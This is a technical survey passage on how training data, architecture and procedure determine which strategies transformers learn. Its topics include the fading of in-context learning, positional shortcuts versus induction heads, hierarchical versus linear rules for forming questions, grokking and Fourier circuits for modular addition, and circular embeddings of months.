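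The order of the data affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied trials first used the rule more than people who saw the repetitive trials first, and they remembered familiar pictures just as well. Transformers trained in either order lost the first strategy while learning the second.

### Why in-context learning fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They made every prompt bursty, so copying always gave the right answer. Even so, in-context accuracy peaked and then slowly declined. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline.

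Singh and colleagues suggest that the cause is how attention works. An induction head always gives some weight to images that don't match, so the model never assigns full probability to its answer. Raising the probability of a correct answer still lowers the training loss, so a long enough run favours a strategy that depends less on finding a match.

Evidence also suggests that the strategies compete for space in the model. Wider models, which have more room in the residual stream, lost in-context learning more slowly. When Singh and colleagues trained models on data that permitted only one strategy, extra width consistently helped recall but not in-context learning, so the slower fading in wide models is probably due to less competition. A penalty on large weights stopped the fading for as long as they trained the model, but the model then learned to recall few labels or none.

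Changes to the data only postponed the decline of in-context learning. More characters gave a higher peak and a slower fall. For the same total of 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each worked better than 1,600 with 160 each. A Zipfian exponent of 1 delayed both the rise and the fall, and an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning from appearing. In-context learning did not fade in Reddy's network, perhaps because that network was much smaller and did not train on a fixed set of images.

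*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) kept the data fixed and changed the model. It compared an ordinary 12-layer transformer with two alternatives. One passes its input through the same four layers three times, and the other starts with four layers and copies them during training until it has 12. Both alternatives kept more in-context learning than the ordinary model and recalled fewer labels.

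The effect of depth is unclear. Kapl and colleagues' four-layer model kept about as much in-context learning as the model grown from it, and more than the ordinary 12-layer model. But *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found stronger in-context learning with 12 layers than with four, and Singh and colleagues had found no consistent effect. Chen and colleagues also enlarged the network that encodes the images, which nearly eliminated in-context learning. They think a more detailed encoding of the query makes recall easy enough for the model to ignore the other images in the prompt.

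### The hybrid strategy that takes over

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, investigated what replaces in-context learning. They used a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. There were 12,800 characters. Each prompt had two pairs before the query, one of which always showed the query's character.

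Suppose that characters A, B and C have the labels 24, 25 and 31 in training, and that the query is A. Three possible strategies would give these answers:

| Test | Pairs in the prompt | Copying | Pure recall | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | A 24, B 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| New labels | A 0, B 1 | 0 | 24 | Guess |
| Correct label absent | B 25, C 31 | Guess | 24 | Guess |
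| Correct label beside the wrong image | B 24, C 31 | Guess | 24 | 24 |
| Labels swapped | A 25, B 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

At the end of training, the model was barely above chance when the correct label was absent from the prompt. When the label was present but beside the wrong image, the model was right 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess between the two labels. So it had learned to recognize which label in the prompt belonged to the query, rather than to produce labels from memory alone. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*. Between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts, the model could use both copying and the hybrid, and its answers to the swapped-label test changed from the first to the second.

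The two strategies share most of their circuit:

1. For copying, the first layer adds information about each image to the position of the label after it. The second layer finds the label whose image matches the query and copies that label to the output.
2. For the hybrid, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead, so a label's position holds information about the label alone. The second layer finds the label that belonged to the query in training and copies it in the same way.

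To check that only the first layer changes, Singh and colleagues took copies of the model saved at different points in training and replaced each copy's second layer with the one from the end of training. This made little difference to the behaviour of copies saved after the earliest stage. When the researchers froze the first layer part-way through training, the change of strategy stopped.

The shared circuit also explains why the model learns to copy at all if it later abandons copying. Singh and colleagues trained a model on prompts with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works, and learning stalled for a long time. When they gave the model a finished second layer from a hybrid model, it learned to copy quickly. In a stricter test, they took the second layer from a model whose training data allowed the hybrid but not copying. This layer still helped if they took it after about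 10 to 32 million prompts, but not earlier or later.

Copying develops early because it can use the same second layer as the hybrid and its own first layer is quicker to learn. But the two strategies need different first layers, so they also compete. If the hybrid is complete before copying starts, copying never appears. This may be why Chan and colleagues saw no in-context learning on some distributions.

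Singh and colleagues put this mixture of cooperation and competition into a small mathematical model:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + k‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁ is the copying error, which is zero when three lists of numbers, a, b and c, all have their correct values. E₂ is the hybrid's error, which is zero when d, b and c are all correct. The shared lists b and c represent the second layer, while a and d represent the two versions of the first. The last term of the loss penalizes having both versions. Copying is faster to learn because a has 20 numbers and d has 160. If μ is above zero, perfect copying still leaves a loss of μ × E₂, so training then builds d and afterward removes a. If μ is zero, copying alone brings the loss to zero, so it persists.

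Singh and colleagues looked for a change to the data that would bring μ to zero. Copying is at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid matches a drawing to a label that never varies. They removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the query, though each character still had 20 drawings across the training data. In-context learning then lasted to the end of training in the small model.

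The change also worked in a 12-layer model with eight pairs per prompt, where in-context learning showed no sign of declining. This evidence is weaker, because in-context learning fades more slowly in the larger model and did not disappear completely even without the change. Training on text may help in-context learning last for the same reason, since a repeated word usually consists of the same tokens each time.

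### Resetting the token embeddings

A model can also fail to use the prompt because it has learned too little about a particular token. An English speaker who has never seen the word "gluck" can still tell that it is a noun in "the gluck is wug". Anand, Lepori and colleagues call this ability *structural in-context learning* in *Dual Process Learning* (2025). They test it by replacing a token's embedding with random numbers, so that the model has only the rest of the sentence to use.

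In MultiBERTs, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training, a probe on the models' activations could distinguish nouns from adjectives early in training, even when both had random embeddings. By the end of training, the probe's accuracy had fallen to chance. Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, showed a similar decline. Some fading therefore occurs in models trained on ordinary text, although probes give only indirect evidence of what a model uses.

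Anand and colleagues then trained small models on artificial sentences in which the model had to work out whether a word was a noun or an adjective. With 10,000 words and a Zipfian exponent of 1.5, ordinary training gave good results on common words and poor ones on rare words. They tried two remedies:

- *Active forgetting*, an existing method, replaces all the token embeddings with random ones at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps. The model cannot rely on what it has stored about a word, so it learns to use the sentence. But it also never keeps anything in its embeddings.
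- *Temporary forgetting* stops the resets after a chosen number of steps and then continues with ordinary training. The model keeps its ability to use the sentence, and the common words gradually acquire stored answers.

After temporary forgetting, models answered from memory for frequent words and from the sentence for rare ones. Their accuracy on rare words and on words with random embeddings was almost perfect. The penalty on large weights that preserved in-context learning in the 2023 study by Singh and colleagues did not produce this result. Longer periods of resets made the model rely more on the sentence, so the method also gives some control over the balance between memory and the sentence.

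Temporary forgetting changes the training procedure, not the data, so it is no evidence that a choice of data could produce the same combination at such a high exponent. The data did matter in these experiments, however, because the models learned to use the sentence only if some words could be either a noun or an adjective.

Anand and colleagues also used a related method to fine-tune an existing language model, GPT-2 large. At each step, they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings and restored the original embeddings afterwards. After 2,000 steps, the model was much better at simple logical arguments containing an unknown term, while ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped. They describe this as a proof of concept and have not tested temporary forgetting in the pretraining of a large model.

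## How varied positions and complex sentences discourage shortcuts

In the experiments with labelled images, the main alternative to copying from the prompt was recalling the label from the weights. But a model can also use the prompt and follow the wrong rule, such as copying from a position that always held the answer in training, or choosing a verb because it comes first in the sentence. These shortcuts don't rely on stored information about particular words or images, so adding more words or images won't necessarily discourage them.

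### Copying by position or by content

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a special *trigger* token occurs twice. The same token follows both triggers, and the model has to predict this answer token after the second. Random filler tokens appear before the first trigger and between the answer's first occurrence and the second trigger.

In each training sequence, the two gaps have the same length. If each gap contains ℓ tokens, the answer is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3. The model can use an induction head, which finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. It can also use a *positional shortcut* and copy the token at position (T + 1)/2, the middle of the sequence, regardless of what the tokens are. Both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence, however many gap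 lengths the data contain.

They give different answers when the gaps are unequal, so Kawata and colleagues used such sequences as an out-of-distribution test. In these examples, # is the trigger and k is the answer:

| Gaps | Sequence | Induction head | Positional shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 3 | c f a # k b d e # | k | k |
| 1 and 5 | c # k f a b d e # | k | a |

### The max-sum ratio

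Which strategy the model learns depends on how varied the gap lengths are. Kawata and colleagues measure this with the *max-sum ratio*:

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

Here q_ℓ is the probability that a training sequence has gaps of length ℓ. The numerator is the largest value of q_ℓ / ℓ for any length, and the denominator is the sum over all lengths. A lower ratio means more varied data. If all lengths in a range are equally likely, the ratio takes these values:

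| Gap lengths in training | R |
| --- | --- |
| A single length | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.48 |
| 10 to 13 | 0.28 |

The second and third rows both have four lengths. But dividing by ℓ gives short gaps more weight, so a gap of length 1 contributes almost half of the sum in the second row. In the third row, the four lengths contribute nearly equal amounts, and R is close to its minimum of 0.25.

Kawata and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer transformer with unlimited training data and proved that R has two cut-offs, both of order 1/n, where n is the number of different triggers in the data. If R is below the lower cut-off, the trained model gives the right answer for every pair of gaps that fits into its context. If R is above the upper one, the model fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. The theorem does not give exact values for the cut-offs, but doubling the number of triggers roughly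 halves them.

A second theorem extends this conclusion to finite data, although the number of training sequences it requires grows roughly as the fifth power of the vocabulary size. The proofs assume gaps of at least four tokens, so the row for lengths 1 to 4 only illustrates the formula.

### Why position loses strength and content does not

The reason for the threshold is visible in the weights that control attention. After training, these weights contain two kinds of link:

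- A positional link connects the position of the second trigger to the position of the answer. For gaps of three tokens, it runs from position 9 to position 5. For gaps of four, it runs from 11 to 6.
- A trigger link connects the trigger to any position that comes directly after the same trigger. This is the induction head.

Attention starts out spread evenly over a sequence's T tokens, so each training sequence strengthens one positional link and the trigger link by an amount proportional to 1/T. Sequences with different gap lengths strengthen different positional links, but they all strengthen the same trigger link. The strength of the strongest positional link is therefore proportional to the largest value of q_ℓ / T, and that of the trigger link to the sum of these values. Since T is roughly proportional to ℓ, the ratio between the two strengths is approximately R.

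The number of triggers matters because each trigger has its own link. With n equally common triggers, each one receives only 1/n of the evidence, while all the sequences with a given gap length still strengthen the same positional link. So the trigger link is stronger when R is below about 1/n. With two triggers, a simplified version of the calculation gives these strengths:

| Gap lengths in training | Strongest positional link | Trigger link |
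| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 only | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

Kawata and colleagues trained models on these two datasets and plotted the weights. The link from position 9 to position 5 dominated in the first model, and the trigger links dominated in the second.

These trigger links are narrower than the induction heads in language models, which work for any repeated token. A token that never served as a trigger in training would have no link. Because each trigger needs its own link, adding triggers makes the task harder here. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, adding characters encouraged the model to use the prompt because it made memorizing harder. Adding triggers doesn't weaken the positional shortcut in the same way, since the shortcut is the same for every trigger.

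### The cost of long gaps and the evidence from experiments

Long gaps lower R, so the data need fewer different lengths. With ten triggers, a threshold of exactly 1/10 and all lengths equally common, the data need more than 12,000 different lengths if the shortest gap is one token, but only 17 if it is ten tokens. However, long sequences take more compute, because the compute for attention grows with the square of their length.

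Kawata and colleagues found the distribution that keeps R at 1/n with the least average compute per sequence. It uses only lengths from 1 to n, each with a probability proportional to the length. For four triggers, lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. R is then 0.25, slightly lower than for equally common lengths from 10 to 13, and the average squared gap length is 10 instead of about 134. This calculation leaves out the number of training sequences, so a developer who also wanted to save data might choose a different distribution.

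To test the theory, Kawata and colleagues trained one-layer models on 8,192 sequences each, varying the shortest and longest gaps within a range from 3 to 15 tokens. With the shortest gap fixed, accuracy on unequal gaps tended to rise with the longest gap. With more triggers, the models needed a wider range of gaps to reach the same accuracy.

The models also made the kinds of errors that the theory predicts. Some copied the token in the middle of the sequence, most often when the shortest and longest training gaps were nearly the same. Others copied the token at the position where the answer appears in the shortest training sequences, regardless of where the second trigger was. Both errors became rarer as the range of gaps widened.

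The theory greatly simplifies training. Each of the model's two weight matrices takes a single large step, whereas ordinary training takes many small ones. The input at each position also includes the identity of the previous token. In an ordinary transformer, an earlier layer must first learn to supply this information, and that delay can determine which strategy the model adopts. The model also has a separate code for every absolute position, and Kawata and colleagues do not establish which positional shortcuts would form in models that represent the distance between tokens instead.

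Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer in the ordinary way, without the built-in information about previous tokens. The training data had 32,768 sequences, with a vocabulary of 32 tokens and a single trigger. More varied gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps, though the transition was less sharp. The researchers stopped training at 90% accuracy on sequences with equal gaps, so the experiment does not show whether the induction head would last with further training. In the image experiments, models often lost in-context learning only after much longer training.

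### Two rules for forming a question

Sentence structure can also determine whether a model learns a shortcut. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into yes/no questions. In English, this means moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. The model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

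A *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. A *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so the model has to know which words belong to which clause. The two rules agree on this sentence and on all the other questions in training. They disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

- The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

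The out-of-distribution test contains only sentences of this second kind. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

"My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is a *center-embedded* sentence, because one clause interrupts another. In a *right-branching* sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, like "that do wait" in the first example. Center-embedded sentences cannot appear among the training questions, because they would reveal which rule is correct. But the training data also include a second task, in which the model only repeats a statement, and these statements can have any structure.

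Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the statements. They trained six-layer models with a 72-word vocabulary on each dataset, using 50 random seeds to set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Every model scored 100% on new questions of the same kind as those in training. When the statements were all right-branching, or when there were no statements, no model scored above 75% on the out-of-distribution test. When the statements were all center-embedded, the models strongly tended to follow the hierarchical rule.

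None of the center-embedded statements showed a model how to turn such a sentence into a question. Qin and colleagues attribute the statements' effect to what a model must do to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the main verb directly follows its subject, so a model can choose between "does" and "do" by looking at the previous word. In a center-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length, with its own verb, separates the subject from the main verb. The model then has to keep track of two subject-verb pairs, and they argue that representing the sentence as a tree is a more efficient way to do that. They did not trace the circuits that would confirm this.

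A similar effect appeared in four-layer models that changed sentences from the past to the present tense. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should become "smiles" because the subject is "zebra", but a linear rule that uses the nearest noun gives "smile". In training, the two nouns were always both singular or both plural, so the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule gave the same verb.

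Qin and colleagues varied the share of center-embedded training sentences while keeping the total number of sentences the same. The models applied the hierarchical rule to new center-embedded sentences at every proportion, but they applied it to sentences with a phrase such as "behind the peacocks" only when center-embedded sentences made up a large share of the training data. Clauses like "the keys that unlock the cabinet" had a stronger effect on how the models treated these phrases than clauses like "the keys that the bear uses", although the two types worked equally well in the question task.

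### How many sentence structures a rule needs

Center-embedded statements did not always lead to a rule. The number of different *syntax trees* in the data also mattered. A syntax tree shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases and clauses. "My unicorn entertains her tyrannosaurus" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have different words but the same tree.

Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 questions and 50,000 center-embedded statements in each dataset and varied only the number of trees among the statements:

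| Number of different trees | Usual result |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Stable training, but no general rule |
| Intermediate | Unstable training |
| High | Stable training and the hierarchical rule |

Qin and colleagues tested what the models trained on few trees had learned by sorting the test sentences by how many edits it takes to turn their trees into one from the statements. Models that saw a single tree used the hierarchical rule on sentences with that tree or a very similar one, but scored about 25%, which is chance, on very different trees. They had memorized how to treat a particular structure, though they could apply this to new words. With five trees, accuracy no longer depended on the number of edits.

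Training on more trees can also lead models to the linear rule. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with statements that were 99% right-branching and 1% center-embedded, and varied the number of distinct syntax trees in that 1%. Training was again stable with few or many trees and unstable with an intermediate number, but this time the models trained on many trees learned the linear rule. The variety of structures made the models follow a general rule, and the proportion of center-embedded sentences determined which rule they learned.

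This result also explains an odd finding. Models that saw only right-branching statements scored about 25% on the test, so they followed neither rule. After Qin and colleagues replaced 1% of these statements with center-embedded ones, the median score fell to 0%, which means they now followed the linear rule. Center-embedded statements normally favour the hierarchical rule, but these few added only enough variety for the models to generalize, not enough to make them adopt that rule.

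### Why models trained on the same mixture disagree

Intermediate proportions gave the least predictable results. Adding just 1% of right-branching statements to center-embedded ones made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. At 10%, some seeds led to one rule and some to the other, and many runs settled on neither.

Qin and colleagues measured instability with the *total variation*, the average absolute change in out-of-distribution accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. A run that jumped between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint would have a total variation of 0.6, and a run that stayed at 100% would have zero. Mixed data produced more runs with high total variation. The runs with stable accuracy ended at either 100% or 0%, whatever the mixture, so a median of 50% would describe almost none of them.

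Accuracy on ordinary questions did not reveal this. By the time their training loss levelled off, all 50 runs on the original dataset had mastered the training questions but still scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test. Many of them later moved towards the hierarchical rule, but some swung back and forth until training ended after 300,000 steps. A developer who stopped one of these runs a few thousand steps earlier or later could get a model with a different rule.

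Qin and colleagues suggest that the two rules compete, with right-branching statements favouring one and center-embedded statements the other. More runs were unstable on mixed data, which fits this explanation but is weaker evidence than Gibson and colleagues' interventions on the circuits of their Markov chain models.

Li and colleagues looked inside 79 models trained on the question task, each with about 19 million parameters. The models shared an architecture and differed essentially only in their seeds, but they formed two clusters, one for each rule. In 59 of them, an attention head attended to the main auxiliary when the model began to write the question. About three quarters of the models with such a head followed the hierarchical rule, compared with about 40% of those without one. Yet ablating these heads changed the average out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage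 point. The heads help predict which rule a model follows, but they don't seem necessary for following it.

Factors other than the data also influence which strategy a model adopts. Li and colleagues' parentheses models could fit their training strings either by counting the opening and closing parentheses or by checking that they nest correctly. Changing the initial weights affected the choice about as much as changing the order of the training data, and in some settings either one changed out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 points. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, and two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer ones. A penalty on large weights favoured nesting in two-layer models but counting in the others.

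Kawata and colleagues' theory cannot produce such differences between seeds because the weights start at zero and the data is unlimited, so the training distribution alone determines the result. In ordinary training, the theory's threshold may therefore look more like a range, with different seeds giving different strategies near the middle.

### Which kinds of variety help

In both studies, the shortcut was consistent with all the training data. The middle position was correct for every gap length, and the first auxiliary was correct in every training question. Varied gaps still helped, because the model had to learn the positional shortcut separately for each length. Center-embedded statements also helped, because a model could no longer predict every verb from the word before it.

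Variety that left these regularities intact did not discourage shortcuts. Using more triggers weakened the induction head, and models given new words in the same few syntax trees still memorized structures. Using more trees in data dominated by right-branching statements even made the linear rule more common. To discourage a shortcut, a developer therefore has to know which regularity it depends on and vary that regularity.

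Varied examples can also be too hard for the model. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which points in a network are connected if the network's diameter, the greatest number of steps between two connected points, is at most 3^L, or nine steps for two layers. The model learns this method if most of the training networks are within the limit, and otherwise learns an unreliable heuristic.

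In natural text, the effect of complex sentences is much smaller than in Qin and colleagues' artificial English. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia. One version of the data left out sentences with a noun between the subject and its verb or with deeply embedded clauses. In the other version, half of the data came from a corpus that included such sentences. They then trained all the models on a second set of English text that lacked such sentences, updating only the embeddings.

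Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the models preferred the correct verb form when another noun came between the subject and the verb. Chance was 50%. Models trained on the complex sentences in the first stage scored 61.5%, compared with 56.0% for the others. On a smaller test built from natural sentences, the scores were 69.9% and 61.4%. The second stage contained no complex sentences, which may have weakened the effect, so a model trained in a single stage might show a larger one.

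The gain was smaller when the first stage was in another language: 1.7 percentage points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. It also depended on the two stages sharing some tokens. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used English in both stages but gave every token a new code in the second, the gain fell to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping the same codes for just 1,000 tokens restored it. The models could apply what they had learned from the complex sentences only if some tokens in the second text were already familiar, so they had not learned a fully abstract rule.

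## Symbols with fixed meanings and geometric features

When a token has a stable meaning, a model can store that meaning in the token's embedding. Embeddings are *geometric features* when the distances or angles between them carry information, as with numbers placed on a circle. Storing meanings this way differs from memorizing answers because the model can use these features to calculate answers that were not in its training data.

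The simplest example is addition modulo a prime number p, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5. Each number from 0 to p − 1 has its own token, which stands for that number in every equation. If the tokens changed their values from prompt to prompt, embeddings arranged in a fixed circle would be useless, and the model would need another strategy.

### Filling in an addition table

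In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ stands for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97. The models had two layers and about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings. The equations represented each number with an arbitrary symbol instead of its digits, so the models could learn about a number only from the equations it appeared in. The researchers trained the models on a random share of all possible equations and tested them on the rest.

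One model trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, fewer than 5,000 equations. It got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only after almost a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization *grokking*. In the regression and Markov chain experiments, models often generalized first and memorized later. The order is reversed here, probably because such a small set of equations is quick to memorize.

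The delay depended strongly on how much of the table was in the training data. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of the results of combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the training data held between 25% and 30% of the table, each one-point decrease lengthened the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%, so a cut from 30% to 25% would make it about five to eight times as long. The models still eventually reached nearly perfect accuracy, and memorizing the training equations took no longer with less data. With larger shares, accuracy on the training and test equations rose more or less together.

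Models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, needed less than half as much data as models trained with most other changes to the training procedure. But on some tables, no model learned to fill in the missing entries. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, models only memorized the entries they were trained on, even when those made up 95% of the table.

### Adding numbers by rotation

Power and colleagues had noticed that the weights of some models arranged the numbers in a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a model uses such circles to add. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, or about 3,800 of the 12,769 pairs, and found a circuit with three steps:

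1. The embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the *frequency*. It sets how far around the circle the point moves when a increases by one.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two inputs, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This adds the two angles.
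3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)). The score is highest when c equals a + b modulo 113.

With a modulus of 5 and k = 1, the numbers 0 to 4 are 72° apart. To add 3 and 4, the circuit starts from the points at 216° and 288°. The cosine of the sum is (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and its sine is 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, which belongs to the number 2. The candidates then get these scores:

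| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One circle is enough to find the answer, but a second increases the margin over the closest wrong answer from 0.69 to 2.50. The wider margin matters much more with 113 numbers, because the closest wrong answer on any single circle then scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' model used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five cosines peak at the right answer and partly cancel one another elsewhere.

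The evidence for this *Fourier circuit* includes regular patterns in the weights and interventions. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the model's outputs, the loss rose significantly. When they kept only those five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. The MLP's activations carried the sines and cosines of the sum in ten directions, and deleting these directions made the model worse than a uniform guess.

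Knowing the circuit also let Nanda and colleagues see what happened before the model generalized. They removed the five frequencies at different points in training and checked how well the model did on its training equations. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, removing them made no difference, so the model was relying on memorized answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied increasingly on the circuit, although its test loss barely changed. The test loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what the model had memorized.

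Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the models did not generalize, probably because the Fourier circuit's only advantage is that it needs smaller weights. When training included a large enough share of the table, the models generalized without delay. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both grokking and periodic features outside text too, in an image generator that added numbers shown as pictures, with each number always shown as the same picture.

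### Several circuits from one table

Models that embed numbers in a circle can add them in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer models on addition modulo 59 and found two main procedures. The "Clock" adds the angles, as in Nanda and colleagues' model. The "Pizza" averages the two points and uses the direction of their midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half their sum.

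The Pizza has a weakness that distinguishes it from the Clock. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. The right answer therefore gets a lower score the closer the two inputs are to being opposite, whereas in the Clock the distance between the inputs makes no difference. Pizza models compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza model with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

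The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the strength of attention and the width of the model, the models switched sharply between the two procedures, though some used neither. The training set was the same throughout, so in this case the data favoured a circular arrangement, but the architecture determined the procedure. The number of circles, or frequencies, also varies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that one-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers, and one-layer transformers used far fewer.

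A circle can also be hard to see if the researcher lists the numbers in the wrong order. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so multiplying 4 by 3 means adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5. The powers repeat every 4 steps, so 2⁵ equals 2¹, or 2, which matches 12 modulo 5. Power and colleagues pointed out that, to a network that sees only arbitrary symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1.

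Earlier analyses had nevertheless concluded that multiplication models use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this conclusion to the order in which the numbers were arranged. When the numbers are sorted by their exponents, only a few frequencies stand out. For a modulus that isn't prime, there may be no single order that works. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that a small transformer multiplying modulo 165 sorted the numbers into classes by the factors they share with 165 and used separate periodic features within each class.

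### How word statistics place seasons on a circle

Ordinary text contains no complete table of calendar arithmetic, yet language models also arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain this by how often words occur near each other. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. For two words i and j, they define an association score:

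Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur close together, and PᵢPⱼ is the probability expected if the words were unrelated. The score is positive for words that occur together more often than expected by chance. Earlier work had shown that word embedding models approximately learn the strongest *eigenvectors* of the matrix of these scores. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the matrix, is only scaled by a constant, its *eigenvalue*. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, and a larger eigenvalue spreads the words further apart along that coordinate.

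On Wikipedia, the score for two months depends mainly on the interval between them. January and February, for example, are about as strongly associated as November and December. If the score depends only on the interval, each row of the matrix of scores is a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves.

Four seasons are enough to show how this produces a circle. Suppose that each season has a score of 3 with itself, 2 with its neighbours and 1 with the opposite season:

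| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so that list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. There are four eigenvectors in all:

| Eigenvector | Shape | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Constant | 8 |
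| (1, 0, −1, 0) | Cosine, one cycle a year | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | Sine, one cycle a year | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | Two cycles a year | 0 |

The first eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so it does not distinguish them. The last has an eigenvalue of 0 and contributes nothing. Scaling each of the other two to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), in order around a circle. These two eigenvalues are always equal when the score depends only on the interval; unequal ones would stretch the circle into an ellipse. The scores here are invented, and real ones lie between −2 and 2, but dividing the whole matrix by a constant would only shrink the circle.

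Twelve months produce more waves. The association between two months weakens smoothly as the interval between them grows, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, and a plot of the two strongest coordinates shows a circle. The faster waves bend this circle into a saddle in further dimensions. Historical years don't form a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve for them.

Karkada and colleagues checked these predictions against word embeddings built from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and against the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter language model. The shapes matched well. The word "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma's activations it shifted towards its proper place when the prompt made clear that it was a month. The theory does not explain this use of context because its proofs cover only fixed word embeddings.

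### Months that never occur together

Karkada and colleagues next removed the direct evidence for the circle by setting the matrix's 144 scores between months to zero, the value for unrelated words. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they edited the matrix, not the text. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still lay on a circle in the right order, and their similarities closely matched the original scores.

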